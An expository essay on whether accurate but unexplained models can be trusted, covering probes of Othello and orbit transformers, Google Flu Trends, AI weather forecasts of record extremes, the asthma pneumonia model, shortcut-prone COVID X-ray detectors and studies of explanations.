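Vafa and colleagues trained several kinds of network to predict the next move in the board game Othello from the moves so far, and each network's top choice was legal about 90% of the time. They then used the probe to test whether the networks relied on the position of the pieces. The transformer scored 0.70 out of 1 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A transformer without any training on the game scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict moves had not made the trained transformer rely more on the board.

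The networks tended to treat two different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. This shortcut is sensible for predicting legal moves, but it doesn't help with questions such as which player has more pieces. Networks that did better on the probe also did better when Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned them to answer such questions. There had been little sign of this difficulty in how well the networks did at their original task.

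### What a shorter memory changes

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Kepler to Newton* that the network failed on orbits partly because of how Vafa and colleagues had designed it. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own label, so the network began training with no information about which bins were close together in space. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had recovered only a rough map, in which a circular orbit looked like a fuzzy cloud of points. A network that can't represent distance accurately is unlikely to learn a law that depends on distance.

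They therefore gave their own networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers. But small errors then accumulated as a network predicted one position after another, and the predicted planet could fall into the sun. Adding random noise to the past positions during training made the predictions much more stable. Even then, the network fitted ellipses, as Kepler had, and did not learn Newton's account.

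What finally made the difference was the number of past positions that the network could see. In Newton's mechanics, a short history is enough to continue an orbit:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

The acceleration is the force divided by the planet's mass. A network given only the last two positions can therefore predict well only if it computes something equivalent to the force. A network given 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue along the curve.

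Liu and colleagues used linear probes to look for the force and the ellipse's dimensions inside their networks. A linear probe tests how well a weighted sum of a network's internal values can reproduce a given quantity. In networks given two past positions, the probes accounted for 99.9% of the variation in the force and about 90% of the variation in the ellipse's dimensions. With 100 positions, the figures were about 90% for the force and 99.8% for the ellipse's dimensions.

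These results show that a transformer can learn to represent the force without anyone building the law of gravity into it, so the failure that Vafa and colleagues observed is not an inherent limit of this type of network. But the researchers had to know that two positions were enough, which is substantial physics, and that force was the quantity to look for. Their task was also simpler, because the strength of the sun's pull was the same in every simulation, whereas Vafa and colleagues varied the masses.

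It is also unclear whether the network with the shorter memory would adapt better. Liu and colleagues only speculate that a model that has learned the mechanism will work in situations far outside its training data. Linear probes can show that a network contains information about force, but not that the network would use it in a new task. Vafa and colleagues designed their probe partly to avoid this weakness, so applying it to the new networks would be an obvious next step.

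The networks with longer memories predicted more accurately because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from two. A researcher who chose among the networks by accuracy would have picked Kepler's account over Newton's, although Newton's is closer to the mechanism. In Shmueli's arithmetic, too, the model further from the mechanism made the better forecasts.

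Mazviita Chirimuuta, a philosopher of neuroscience, argued in 2021 that such a conflict is common in her field, where neural networks predict brain activity more accurately than older models but give scientists less understanding of the brain. The orbit experiments support part of this view by showing that rewarding accuracy alone can lead researchers away from a mechanism. They don't show that accurate black boxes must reduce understanding. Black boxes do so when scientists take their predictive success as a reason to stop looking. Liang describes how economists use black boxes to estimate how much of an outcome anyone could predict from the available inputs. If a theory already comes close to that limit, a new equation with the same inputs won't improve predictions much. If it falls well short, there is some pattern left to find.

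### What a doctor on a new ward can check

Suppose a doctor wants to use a risk model on a new ward. She can check whether the patients there are older than any in the training records before she knows their outcomes. If they are, the model will have to extrapolate, as the black boxes did with new lotteries and as weather models do when they forecast record heat. A well-founded theory of how risk rises with age could help her a great deal. A model that is merely readable, such as a decision tree, might do no better than a black box.

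Patients on the new ward may fare differently from similar patients on the old one, perhaps because it uses a newer treatment, even when their recorded details look normal. Any model fitted to the old outcomes can then be wrong, just as all the methods were when people in another country valued the same lotteries differently. Restricting the model to causes does not reliably prevent this, because the effects of those causes may have changed. The doctor needs either outcomes from the new ward or a causal model and knowledge of what changed, which would let her alter the affected part of the model and keep the rest.

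She might also want the model to help her choose a treatment, although it has only predicted risk. This is a new task, even if the patients and their diseases are the same. The orbit experiments give her good reason not to rely on the model's accuracy at predicting risk, however high it is. She would have to test it on cases where the treatment's effect is already known, much as Vafa and colleagues tested their network on forces they could calculate.

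## Forecasting systems in use: influenza and weather

People who forecast influenza or the weather learn within days or weeks whether they were right, whereas a doctor who tries a risk model on a new ward may wait months to learn how her patients fared. The forecasters' records therefore show what happened to accurate but unexplained forecasts when conditions changed.

### Estimating influenza from searches

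Google launched Google Flu Trends in November 2008 to estimate how much influenza there was in the United States from people's searches. Health officials already had a measure from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which collects weekly reports from nearly 3,000 health care providers on the share of visits for flu-like illness (a fever with a cough or sore throat). The CDC publishes each week's figure six days after the week ends and revises it as late reports come in, whereas Google could publish an estimate as soon as the week was over.

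*Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*, by researchers from Google and the CDC (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011), describes the method. Google counted weekly searches for each of 50 million common queries. A program selected about 40 queries that had closely followed the CDC's figures since 2003, and a simple equation converted their share of all searches into an estimate of the share of doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. As a check, Google left one flu season out of the fitting, and the estimates for that season were about as good as those for the others. The model was far simpler than a neural network, but it was a black box to outsiders because Google never published the list of queries.

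*The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) pointed out the risk of choosing from 50 million search queries to fit only 1,152 data points. If just one query in 100,000 matched the figures by accident, there would be 500 accidental matches. Other queries match because they peak in the same season as influenza. Google's developers removed some of these by hand, including searches about high school basketball, which Americans play in winter. The paper called the resulting system "part flu detector, part winter detector". Testing on a held-out season can't reveal this problem, because influenza and basketball come at the same time of year in that season too.

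### A spring pandemic and a winter overestimate

In the spring of 2009, a new strain of influenza, H1N1, reached the United States. Until then, the correlation between Google's estimates and the CDC's figures had been 0.91. From the end of March to the beginning of August, it was 0.29. *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation* (2014) concludes that the system did not detect the pandemic's first wave. When cases surged in the autumn, the correlation recovered to 0.92, but the estimates were much too low. Their typical error was 2.3 percentage points, compared with 0.6 before the pandemic.

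Cook and colleagues found that 48% of the searches the model counted were about complications of influenza, such as bronchitis and pneumonia, and only 8% were about its symptoms. During the pandemic, people searched for complications less than the amount of illness would have suggested, but searches for "symptoms of flu" continued to follow the official figures closely. The team could only suggest reasons, such as the time of year. People with mild illness may also have gone to the doctor more readily, which would also have changed the official figures.

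A doctor who saw the list of queries might have asked what would happen if an outbreak came in warm weather or led to fewer cases of pneumonia. But Google's staff had the list, and the failure still happened.

In September 2009, Google introduced a new model that used about 160 queries, mostly about symptoms. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the official figures for the first wave, but Google had trained the model on that wave, so this is little evidence of how well it could predict. The correlation of 0.99 for the second wave is better evidence, since most of that wave came after the training data ended. Cook and colleagues wrote that the new model gave them more confidence in future estimates.

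In the winter of 2012–13, Google Flu Trends' estimates rose to more than double the CDC's figures and put the peak three weeks late. Kandula and Shaman (2019) calculated in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* that the average squared error that season was 16 times that of the other seasons they studied. Lazer and colleagues found that the problem had begun earlier, with estimates too high in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in August 2011.

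### What went wrong with the searches

The usual explanation was that alarming news reports had led healthy people to search for influenza. Lazer and colleagues thought this could not account for two years of overestimates, and they suspected Google's changes to its search engine. Google reported in June 2011 that it had begun suggesting additional search terms, and in February 2012 that people who searched for symptoms such as "fever" or "cough" would now see possible diagnoses. Either change could lead someone with a cold to search for influenza, and the model would count that search as a sign of influenza.

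The evidence for this account is circumstantial. Because the queries were secret, Lazer and colleagues used a public Google tool to look for similar ones. They found that searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell a cold from influenza, rose and fell with the model's errors. This correlation fits their explanation, but it can't show which changes to the search engine caused the errors or how much each contributed.

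They also showed that anyone who compared the estimates with the official figures could have noticed the problem without being able to explain it, because one week's error predicted the next week's. A simple projection from old CDC figures had an average error about a third lower than Google's. Combining the projection with Google's estimates cut Google's error by about half.

### Correcting the estimates every week

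Kandula and Shaman later tested how much a regular correction would have helped. For every week and region, they trained a random forest to predict the CDC's figure from Google's four most recent estimates and the CDC's figures for the last three weeks. For the current season, they used the CDC figures available at the time, before later revisions. The correction reduced the average squared error by 44% across four seasons. In 2012–13, which they reported separately, the error fell 89%, from 5.75 to 0.62 (their abstract gives 80%).

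The corrected estimates were also more accurate than a forecast from the official figures alone, so the searches contained useful information, but Google had relied on them too heavily. It used the 2009 model until August 2013 and stopped publishing estimates in 2015.

The random forest contained no information about why searches had risen. It could correct the estimates because official figures kept arriving and the errors changed slowly enough for recent weeks to be a guide. When errors change quickly, the correction lags, which may be why the corrected error in 2012–13 was still nearly three times that of the other seasons. A bank that has to wait two years to see who defaults would find it much harder to correct its estimates this way.

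### Two ways to forecast the weather

Weather forecasters see outcomes even sooner, and they have a well-tested theory. A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into boxes and gives each one a temperature, pressure, humidity and wind. Equations for the movement of air and heat determine the values a short time later, and a supercomputer repeats the calculation until it has a forecast for next week. Processes smaller than a box, such as a single cloud, require approximate formulas. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs one of the leading models, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS). A physics-based model also provides a causal explanation, because a meteorologist can warm the sea in the model and calculate the effects.

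An AI weather model is a neural network trained on about forty years of past weather to predict the state of the atmosphere six or twelve hours ahead. It usually contains no equations of atmospheric physics. The network uses each prediction as the starting point for the next, until the forecast covers ten days or more. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) reports that this takes minutes on a single graphics processor, and that AI models now often beat physics-based ones on average accuracy.

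Some forecasting centres therefore run both AI and physics-based models. ECMWF announced in its newsletter in 2025 that an AI system, AIFS ENS, had become operational, and it has continued to issue forecasts from its physics-based model, the IFS. Wessel and colleagues report that other centres are beginning to blend AI forecasts with physics-based ones. Google also produces regular AI forecasts with WeatherNext 2.

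### Can an AI model forecast what it has never seen?

The equations of the atmosphere apply both to record heat and to an ordinary summer day. A neural network trained on past weather has no examples of temperatures beyond the record. Many researchers therefore expected it to do badly with record-breaking heat, as the black boxes did with unfamiliar lotteries.

In 2025, Sun and colleagues removed the strongest tropical cyclones from an AI model's training data. The retrained model was about as accurate as the original on global weather but could not forecast the most intense storms. When they removed strong cyclones from only one ocean basin, the model could still forecast them there to some extent, presumably because it had learned from similar storms elsewhere.

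Another concern was how well AI models forecast cyclones with unusual paths. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compared Pangu-Weather, an AI model from the Chinese company Huawei, with the IFS on 104 cyclones in the north-west Pacific. Both models started from the same ECMWF estimate of current conditions. Pangu-Weather's position errors were 13.5% smaller on average than the IFS's for 83 ordinary cyclones, but 9.4% larger for 14 that turned suddenly.

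Xu and colleagues suggest that the AI model predicts the large-scale winds that steer a cyclone better than it predicts the storm's structure, and that structure matters more when those winds are weak. They also mention the shortage of rare events in the training data. But rarity can't be the whole explanation, because on seven cyclones that moved in loops the AI model's errors were 33% smaller. With so few unusual storms, a handful of forecasts could change either result.

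In April 2026, Zhang and colleagues published the first global comparison of AI and physics-based forecasts of record-breaking weather. They tested three AI models and HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution forecast, on heat, cold and wind that broke the local records set between 1979 and 2017. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they would be, and their errors were larger when records were broken by wider margins. Zhang and colleagues concluded that AI models have a structural difficulty with unprecedented conditions.

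### Why an average hides extremes

Each of the three AI models gave a single value for each place and time, such as 34°C. Wessel and colleagues argue that this made the comparison with HRES unfair. Developers commonly train such models to minimise squared error. Because no forecaster can remove the noise in Shmueli's formula, more than one outcome is always possible, and the expected squared error is smallest when the forecast is the average of the possible outcomes.

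Suppose a city's record high is 40°C, and tomorrow has an 80% chance of reaching 34°C and a 20% chance of reaching 42°C. Forecasting the average, 35.6°C, gives an expected squared error of 10.2, compared with 12.8 for a forecast of 34°C and 51.2 for a forecast of 42°C.

A model trained this way will forecast 35.6°C on every such day. It will never forecast a record, and on the fifth of days when one occurs, its forecast will be 6.4°C too low. HRES calculates one possible course of the weather, so it would forecast 42°C on about a fifth of the days, although often on the wrong ones. Counting how often each model forecast a record would make HRES look much better at extremes, although the two may be based on equally good information.

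Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) add in *Beyond the record* that even a perfect forecast of the average will look worse as researchers select more extreme events. The growing errors that Zhang and colleagues found are therefore not enough to show that the AI models couldn't extrapolate.

A fairer test is whether a system gives a sensible probability to a record. Forecasters estimate this probability with an ensemble, a set of forecasts that differ slightly in their starting conditions or in the model used. If the current record is 40°C and 10 of 50 forecasts exceed it, the forecast probability of a new record is 20%.

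### The heat records of 2022

Wessel and colleagues compared the IFS ensemble with two AI ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, over all land areas in 2022. They counted a temperature as a record when it exceeded the 1979–2017 maximum for that place, month and hour. They also included a version of the IFS ensemble with a simple statistical correction that adjusts each location's forecasts using errors from 2018 and 2019.

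The table shows how often a record was hotter than every member of the ensemble, as a range across forecasts made half a day to five days ahead. The other two columns are for forecasts made three days ahead. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if a record occurs and 0 if it doesn't.

| Ensemble | Records above every member | Cut in Brier score for records, compared with the IFS | Records observed for each one forecast |
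|---|---|---|---|
| IFS | 39–45% | – | 1.48 |
| IFS with correction | 9–16% | 14% | 0.72 |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% | 21% | about 0.95 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 24% | 0.97 |

The uncorrected IFS forecast too few records, and the AI ensembles forecast about the right number. In London on 19 July 2022, the temperature exceeded every IFS forecast made 36 or 12 hours earlier, while the AI ensembles gave substantial probability to temperatures near the observed value.

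A physics-based model can therefore have persistent errors even though its equations describe the causes. The correction removed most of the misses by comparing past forecasts with outcomes, much as Kandula and Shaman's correction did for influenza. But the corrected weather forecasts predicted too many records.

The argument about averages may not explain everything that Zhang and colleagues found. Wessel and colleagues report that when a record was broken, the HRES forecast had been above the average of the IFS ensemble more than 80% of the time. If HRES were like any other member, its forecast should have been above the average only about half the time. HRES may have had another advantage, perhaps from its finer grid.

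The results also depend on what counts as the true temperature. Thermometers don't cover the whole globe, so researchers use reconstructions that combine observations with a physics-based model. Wessel and colleagues mostly used the starting conditions of HRES, which developers had also used to fine-tune both AI systems. They repeated the test with ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather. The HRES data contained about 796,000 records for 2022 and ERA5 about 623,000, but only 317,000 appeared in both. Against ERA5, the AI ensembles lost most of their advantage, and the IFS had the better Brier score for records at some lead times.

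Measurements from 5,778 weather stations gave a more independent check, and the AI ensembles did better there too. WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for records by 10% for forecasts three days ahead and by 19% for forecasts three and a half days ahead. But about half of the station records were higher than any member of the AI ensembles predicted, compared with just over 60% for the IFS. The low miss rates in the table therefore don't apply to temperatures measured at individual stations.

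The study covers one year, one variable and the version of the IFS that ECMWF ran in 2022. In most comparisons, the AI ensembles forecast heat records at least as well as that version did. Wessel and colleagues accept that AI models may still extrapolate poorly.

### Far beyond the record

Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four AI ensembles with the IFS ensemble on temperature records broken by large margins in 2022. They measured each margin in units of the year-to-year standard deviation of local monthly extremes. Their main score penalises both missed records and false alarms, and accounts for how far the temperature exceeds the threshold.

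For heat two days ahead, the AI ensembles scored 18 to 34% better than the IFS at the old record, and 55 to 62% better at two standard deviations above it. These scores are not strong evidence that the ensembles can extrapolate. Only 28 observations passed the higher threshold, and some of them may have come from the same heat wave. On those observations, three of the four AI ensembles did worse than the IFS. They scored better overall because they gave fewer false alarms, whereas the IFS forecast such extreme heat about eight times as often as it occurred.

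Avoiding false alarms matters because people may ignore warnings that are often wrong. But a city that wants to know whether a model will predict an unprecedented heat wave learns little from days without one. The comparison may also have been unfair to the IFS. The records came from ERA5, which all four AI systems were trained on, and the IFS's climate differs slightly from ERA5's. If the IFS runs a degree warmer than ERA5 in some region, it will forecast records there that do not occur in ERA5.

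The evidence for extreme cold is stronger. All four AI ensembles did better than the IFS on the 203 observations that were more than two standard deviations beyond the record. Results for wind were mixed. One small AI model did worse than the IFS throughout, and two others lost their advantage in forecasts a week or more ahead when the winds were far beyond the record.

Van Velthoven and colleagues also repeated a version of Zhang and colleagues' comparison for 2020. For record-breaking temperatures, the AI models had smaller errors than HRES when measured against ERA5, but larger errors when measured against HRES's own starting conditions. HRES predicted the strength of record-breaking winds better with either dataset. Zhang and colleagues' conclusion is therefore better supported for wind than for temperature.

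None of these tests is as demanding as Sun and colleagues' experiment, because a temperature that breaks the record in London may be common in Madrid, and a model trained on data from the whole world has those examples in its training data.

### Where a cyclone goes and how strong it is

Tropical cyclones are a harder test because they are rare and local. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, compared AI ensembles with the IFS ensemble on 178 cyclones. In 2025, the model behind WeatherNext 2 predicted location better than the IFS did for about 90% of the 41 storms they could score. It also better predicted where the strongest winds and lowest pressures would be.

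But the AI ensembles made the winds too weak for much of the forecast, while the IFS stayed within 10% of the reference values. Chalumeau and colleagues took the strongest wind in each member separately, so averaging can't explain the weak winds. A more likely reason is that the training data, ERA5, underestimates the winds in cyclones. The AI forecasts resembled ERA5 even after developers had fine-tuned the models on newer data with stronger winds, though Chalumeau and colleagues caution that this resemblance doesn't prove ERA5 was the cause.

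In real cyclones, wind tends to be stronger when the pressure at the centre is lower. The AI forecasts did reproduce this relationship, with a rank correlation of about −0.83 between wind and central pressure, compared with −0.88 in the reference data. As with the orbits, this doesn't show that the models have learned the law behind the relationship.

The researchers selected storms they knew had reached hurricane strength, so the study does not measure how often the models forecast cyclones that never occur. They scored location using only the ensemble members in which a tracking program found the storm. They also mention another 2026 benchmark, TCBench, in which an American physics-based ensemble forecast cyclone tracks better than the AI ensembles tested. An emergency planner, who needs to know both where a storm will land and how hard the wind will blow, would have good reason to consult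 both kinds of model.

### What AI forecasts take from physics

AI weather models also depend on physics-based ones. Their main source of training data is ERA5, which ECMWF produces by combining observations with a physics-based model that fills the gaps between them. A network trained on ERA5 can learn its systematic errors, such as those in cyclone winds.

Most AI models also need a physics-based system for every forecast. They start from an estimate of the current state of the whole atmosphere, which requires a physics-based model as well as observations. A centre that shut down its physics-based system would therefore have to get its starting conditions from another centre. Wessel and colleagues note that the first AI models to forecast directly from observations have begun to appear, so this dependence may not last.

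Combining the two approaches can work better than using either alone. In *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather* (2025), Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues trained an AI model on 100 years of weather from a simplified physics-based climate model. The AI model's own estimates of how often heat waves of a given strength would occur were wrong even for those that come about once a decade. The researchers then used the model only to predict which of 400 physics-based simulations were heading towards extreme heat, so that they could copy those and drop others. This took about a hundredth of the usual computation for some of the rarest heat waves. The resulting frequencies matched the climate model's for heat waves as rare as once in 50,000 years, though the climate model may itself be wrong about the real world.

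For everyday weather, forecasters can rely on an AI model without knowing how it works, because they can compare thousands of its forecasts with outcomes every day and correct it when its accuracy drifts. They can't do this for the most extreme events because there are too few of them, as with the 28 observations of exceptional heat. For those events, the physics-based model gives forecasters a separate reason to expect a particular outcome, since its equations have been tested in many other conditions. The model's false alarms in 2022 show that forecasters still have to check how it applies those equations.

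## Cases and experiments: can an explanation show that a model is about to fail?

A hospital that uses a model to decide which patients to send home may discover a mistake only after some of them have died, so its staff have good reason to look for mistakes inside the model before using it.

### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, researchers at several American institutions trained models to predict which patients with pneumonia would die. They wanted hospitals to admit the patients at high risk and treat the others at home, which is cheaper and safer for people who don't need a hospital. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts that one of the models, a set of if-then rules, contained a strange rule that gave patients with a history of asthma a lower risk of dying.

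The rule described the records correctly. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit might have sent asthmatics home. Suppose that 5 in 100 asthmatics die with intensive care and 20 in 100 would die without it. A model that predicts a 5% risk for them is right on held-out records, but if the hospital sends them home because of that prediction, 15 more of every 100 die. Testing the model on another hospital's records wouldn't reveal the danger if that hospital also sent its asthmatics to intensive care.

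The rule contained nothing about intensive care. Reading the model led people who knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous to question the rule, but someone who knew how hospitals treated asthmatics had to explain it.

The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which had an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the asthma pattern, though Caruana and colleagues describe no test of this. The researchers knew several ways to remove the pattern, such as retraining the networks without asthmatics, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else needed removing. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received extra care that made them look low-risk. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the asthma pattern, but they could correct that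 by changing one weight.

Caruana and colleagues later used additive models to reanalyze one of the pneumonia datasets, which covered 14,199 patients and 46 inputs. They also used records from a large hospital to predict which patients would return within 30 days of going home.

| Model | AUC, death from pneumonia | AUC, return within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
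| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| Additive model | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs of inputs | 0.858 | 0.783 |

The old neural networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on this pneumonia dataset, so the best additive model came close to them. The researchers of the 1990s had to give up accuracy to get a model they could check, but they would have given up very little with these newer methods.

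The additive model also gave a lower risk to patients with asthma, chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that the latter two groups also got earlier or more aggressive care, but they say somebody would have to investigate before changing the model. In AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a 2017 summary of a talk to the American Association for the Advancement of Science, Caruana adds heart disease to the list. He believes the original neural network had also learned about heart disease and chest pain, but nobody noticed because the rule learner had produced no rules about them. Training a readable model alongside a black box is therefore an incomplete check, since the black box may have learned patterns that the readable model missed.

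The curves also revealed a problem with the data. The model treated all heart rates between 40 and 120 alike, and Caruana and colleagues investigated and found that no patient had a recorded heart rate in that range. For 91% of patients, the records gave a heart rate of zero, which meant that it was normal or that nobody had measured it. An analyst could therefore foresee, before seeing any outcomes, the model's failure at a hospital that entered a normal reading as 80, because the training data contained no such value.

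Correcting a pattern is harder than noticing it. If the hospital deletes the asthma term, the model predicts the same risk for asthmatics as for otherwise similar patients, which probably still underestimates their risk without intensive care. A doctor could redraw the term so that asthma raises the risk, but the records include too few asthmatics who went without special care for her to estimate by how much. Caruana and colleagues warn that their models, though readable, are based on correlation.

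A model can also be too large to inspect easily. The pneumonia model had 56 terms, and a doctor could look at all of them in an afternoon. The hospital readmission model had more than 4,000, so Caruana and colleagues showed only the six that added most to the risk of each of three patients. Those terms explain the three predictions, but a dangerous pattern that affects a few other patients could easily go unnoticed.

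### Letters on an X-ray

In 2020, many researchers reported that neural networks could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, tested whether such networks were detecting the disease. (*Nature Machine Intelligence* published a later version, according to the University of Washington's Allen School (2021).) Researchers in this field tend to publish instructions for building their models instead of the trained models, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, so the team eventually built hundreds of its own versions.

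DeGrave and colleagues trained some detectors on the kind of data that the published studies had used. The X-rays of patients without COVID-19 came from a single American hospital, and those of patients with it were 408 images that other researchers had collected from scientific papers and websites. A detector could therefore tell the two groups apart by any consistent difference between the sources, such as the typeface of a label. They trained other detectors on what looked like better data, in which both kinds of image came from the Valencia region of Spain.

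DeGrave and colleagues report that the two sets of detectors had AUCs of 0.992 and 0.995 on held-out images from their own source, but 0.76 and 0.70 on images from the other source. Since an AUC of 0.5 is chance, the detectors had lost about half of their predictive performance. Simpler models, including a logistic regression on features from a neural network, lost as much. Training on the Spanish data did not prevent this drop, although the team had expected images from one region to contain fewer shortcuts.

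To find out what the detectors were using, the team first made saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a model's output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often highlighted the letters that radiographers add to mark the patient's left or right side. They also highlighted the edges of the image and arrows drawn on it. The team then trained another kind of network to alter X-rays of patients without COVID-19 so that they looked like X-rays of patients with it. This network made the lungs cloudier, as a radiologist would expect, but it frequently changed the letters too.

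Both methods only suggested that the letters mattered, so the team edited the images by hand. They took an X-ray of a patient without COVID-19 and replaced its letter with the one from a COVID-19 patient's X-ray. The detector's estimate of the chance of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50%. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. This is strong evidence that the detector used the letter. Getting it required only two images and no new patients, but it also required somebody who knew that the letter has nothing to do with the disease.

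The fall in accuracy at other hospitals had already shown that something was wrong. Looking inside the detectors showed that the remaining accuracy might also depend partly on shortcuts, because some shortcuts work at more than one hospital. The position of the patient differed between sick and healthy in both datasets, and networks could recognise a patient's sex at hospitals they had not seen. A detector might therefore pass a test at a second hospital partly by using such clues, and fail at a third. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the detectors' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. Their experiments show that these clues were available and that the detectors responded to position, but not how much of the remaining 0.70 or 0.76 each clue accounts for.

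For the first dataset, anyone who knew where the images came from could have predicted the trouble without looking inside the detectors. That is less true of the Spanish dataset, which had seemed safe. And even when the data contain a shortcut, a model may not use it. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from language. In some popular datasets for testing whether one sentence follows from another, a model could often get the right answer from only one of the two sentences. Researchers later found that models trained on both sentences did not necessarily rely on this shortcut. Knowledge of the data can suggest which shortcuts to look for, but somebody has to examine or test the model to learn which ones it uses.

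### Do explanations help people catch mistakes?

Caruana's and DeGrave's teams were experts looking for flaws. Earlier experiments suggest that explanations are much less helpful to ordinary users, who have to notice a mistake while doing another job.

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues asked 3,800 people across several experiments to estimate New York apartment prices with help from a model. Everyone got the same predictions, but only some people could see how the model calculated them. People who could see the calculations of a model with few inputs were better at working out what it would predict. But people who could see a model's calculations were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes. The researchers thought the extra information had overloaded them, leaving less attention for odd features of the apartment.

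Doctors have more knowledge to help them catch a model's mistakes than people guessing apartment prices do. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 American hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Without help, the clinicians' diagnoses were right 73% of the time. An ordinary model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points with a heat map of the X-ray as an explanation. A deliberately biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without the heat map and 9.1 points with it. The heat map recovered about two of the eleven points, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

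The clinicians read short cases online and might be more careful with real patients. A heat map is also a weak explanation for this purpose, because it shows which part of the image affected the output but not how. It can highlight the lungs even when a biased model derives the wrong diagnosis from them.

Better-trained users would not solve the whole problem, because some shortcuts are hard to see in any explanation. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained image models to rely on planted shortcuts, then tested three families of post-hoc explanation. The explanations were ineffective when the user did not know in advance what the shortcut was, especially when it was something like a blurred background, which a heat map can't mark as it can a letter. Some methods also indicated shortcuts in models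 that did not use any. DeGrave and colleagues had an easier case because their most obvious shortcut was a printed letter, and they also carefully tested it by hand.

These results concern particular displays, and an explanation in words might work better or worse. But they show that a hospital can't assume its staff will catch a model's errors just because the screen includes an explanation. People found the asthma rule when they reviewed the whole model before using it, which is a different task from judging one patient after another.

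### Forecasting a network's behaviour from its insides

A person who understands a model should be able to say what it will do with inputs it has never seen. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tested this on 270 small transformers. Each had learned to accept or reject strings of brackets, and the training strings fitted two rules equally well. The counting rule accepts a string if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones. The nesting rule also requires each closing bracket to match an earlier opening one. The training data included strings that satisfy both rules, such as (()), and strings that satisfy neither, such as (())), but none that satisfy only the counting rule, such as ))((.

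All 270 models classified at least 99% of familiar strings correctly. On the unfamiliar ones, 66 accepted every string, as the counting rule requires, and 28 rejected at least 90% of them, as the nesting rule requires. Another 18 classified unfamiliar strings only by whether the first bracket was an opening one, though none of them did this on familiar strings. The remaining models fell in between. Scores on the usual test could not have distinguished these groups.

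Li and colleagues therefore looked at the models' attention heads. An attention head is a part of a transformer that weights how much each earlier symbol contributes to the next step of the calculation. In some models, a head's weights reliably separated the positions that break the nesting rule, where closing brackets had outnumbered opening ones, from the rest. The researchers guessed that a model with such a head would follow the nesting rule on unfamiliar strings, even though they had observed the head only on familiar ones.

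They were mostly right. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected most of the unfamiliar strings. But only 68% of the models that rejected most of the strings had such a head, so looking for one would miss the other 32%.

In a stricter test, Li and colleagues used the head to rank models that they had not used to fit the forecast, and the AUC was 0.85. A forecast from the training settings alone, such as the number of layers, did better, with an AUC of 0.95, so an engineer who has already trained many similar models may not need to look inside the next one. But when they forecast the behaviour of models with a combination of settings that they had left out of the fitting, the settings were almost useless, with an AUC of 0.54, while the head had an AUC of 0.73. A forecast from the head is then still far from reliable, but it gives the engineer information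 that the model's test score and settings could not.

The researchers then flattened the attention in each model, so that every head gave equal weight to all the symbols it could see. If the heads were carrying out the nesting rule, the models should have followed it less closely afterwards. Models with one type of head did, but models with another type, which was just as good a sign of nesting, followed the rule more closely, so the attention pattern in those heads had been hindering the behaviour it helped to predict.

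A fact about a model's insides can therefore be a useful warning, like a barometer reading, without causally explaining the model's behaviour. To change the behaviour, an engineer would need to know which heads caused it.

Even a test of causes can mislead if the engineer runs it only on familiar inputs. Flattening the attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by just 0.6% on average, and this effect correlated only weakly (0.24) with the effect on unfamiliar strings. An engineer who ran the test only on the usual test set would have concluded that the heads hardly mattered.

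Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in 79 larger transformers that turned English statements into questions. In "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", the grammatical rule moves the main clause's auxiliary verb, "does", to the front, whereas the alternative rule moves the first auxiliary, "doesn't". The training sentences fitted both rules. Models with an attention head that focused on the main clause's auxiliary tended to follow the grammatical rule, with an AUC of 0.76 on held-out models. But disabling those heads barely changed the models' behaviour.

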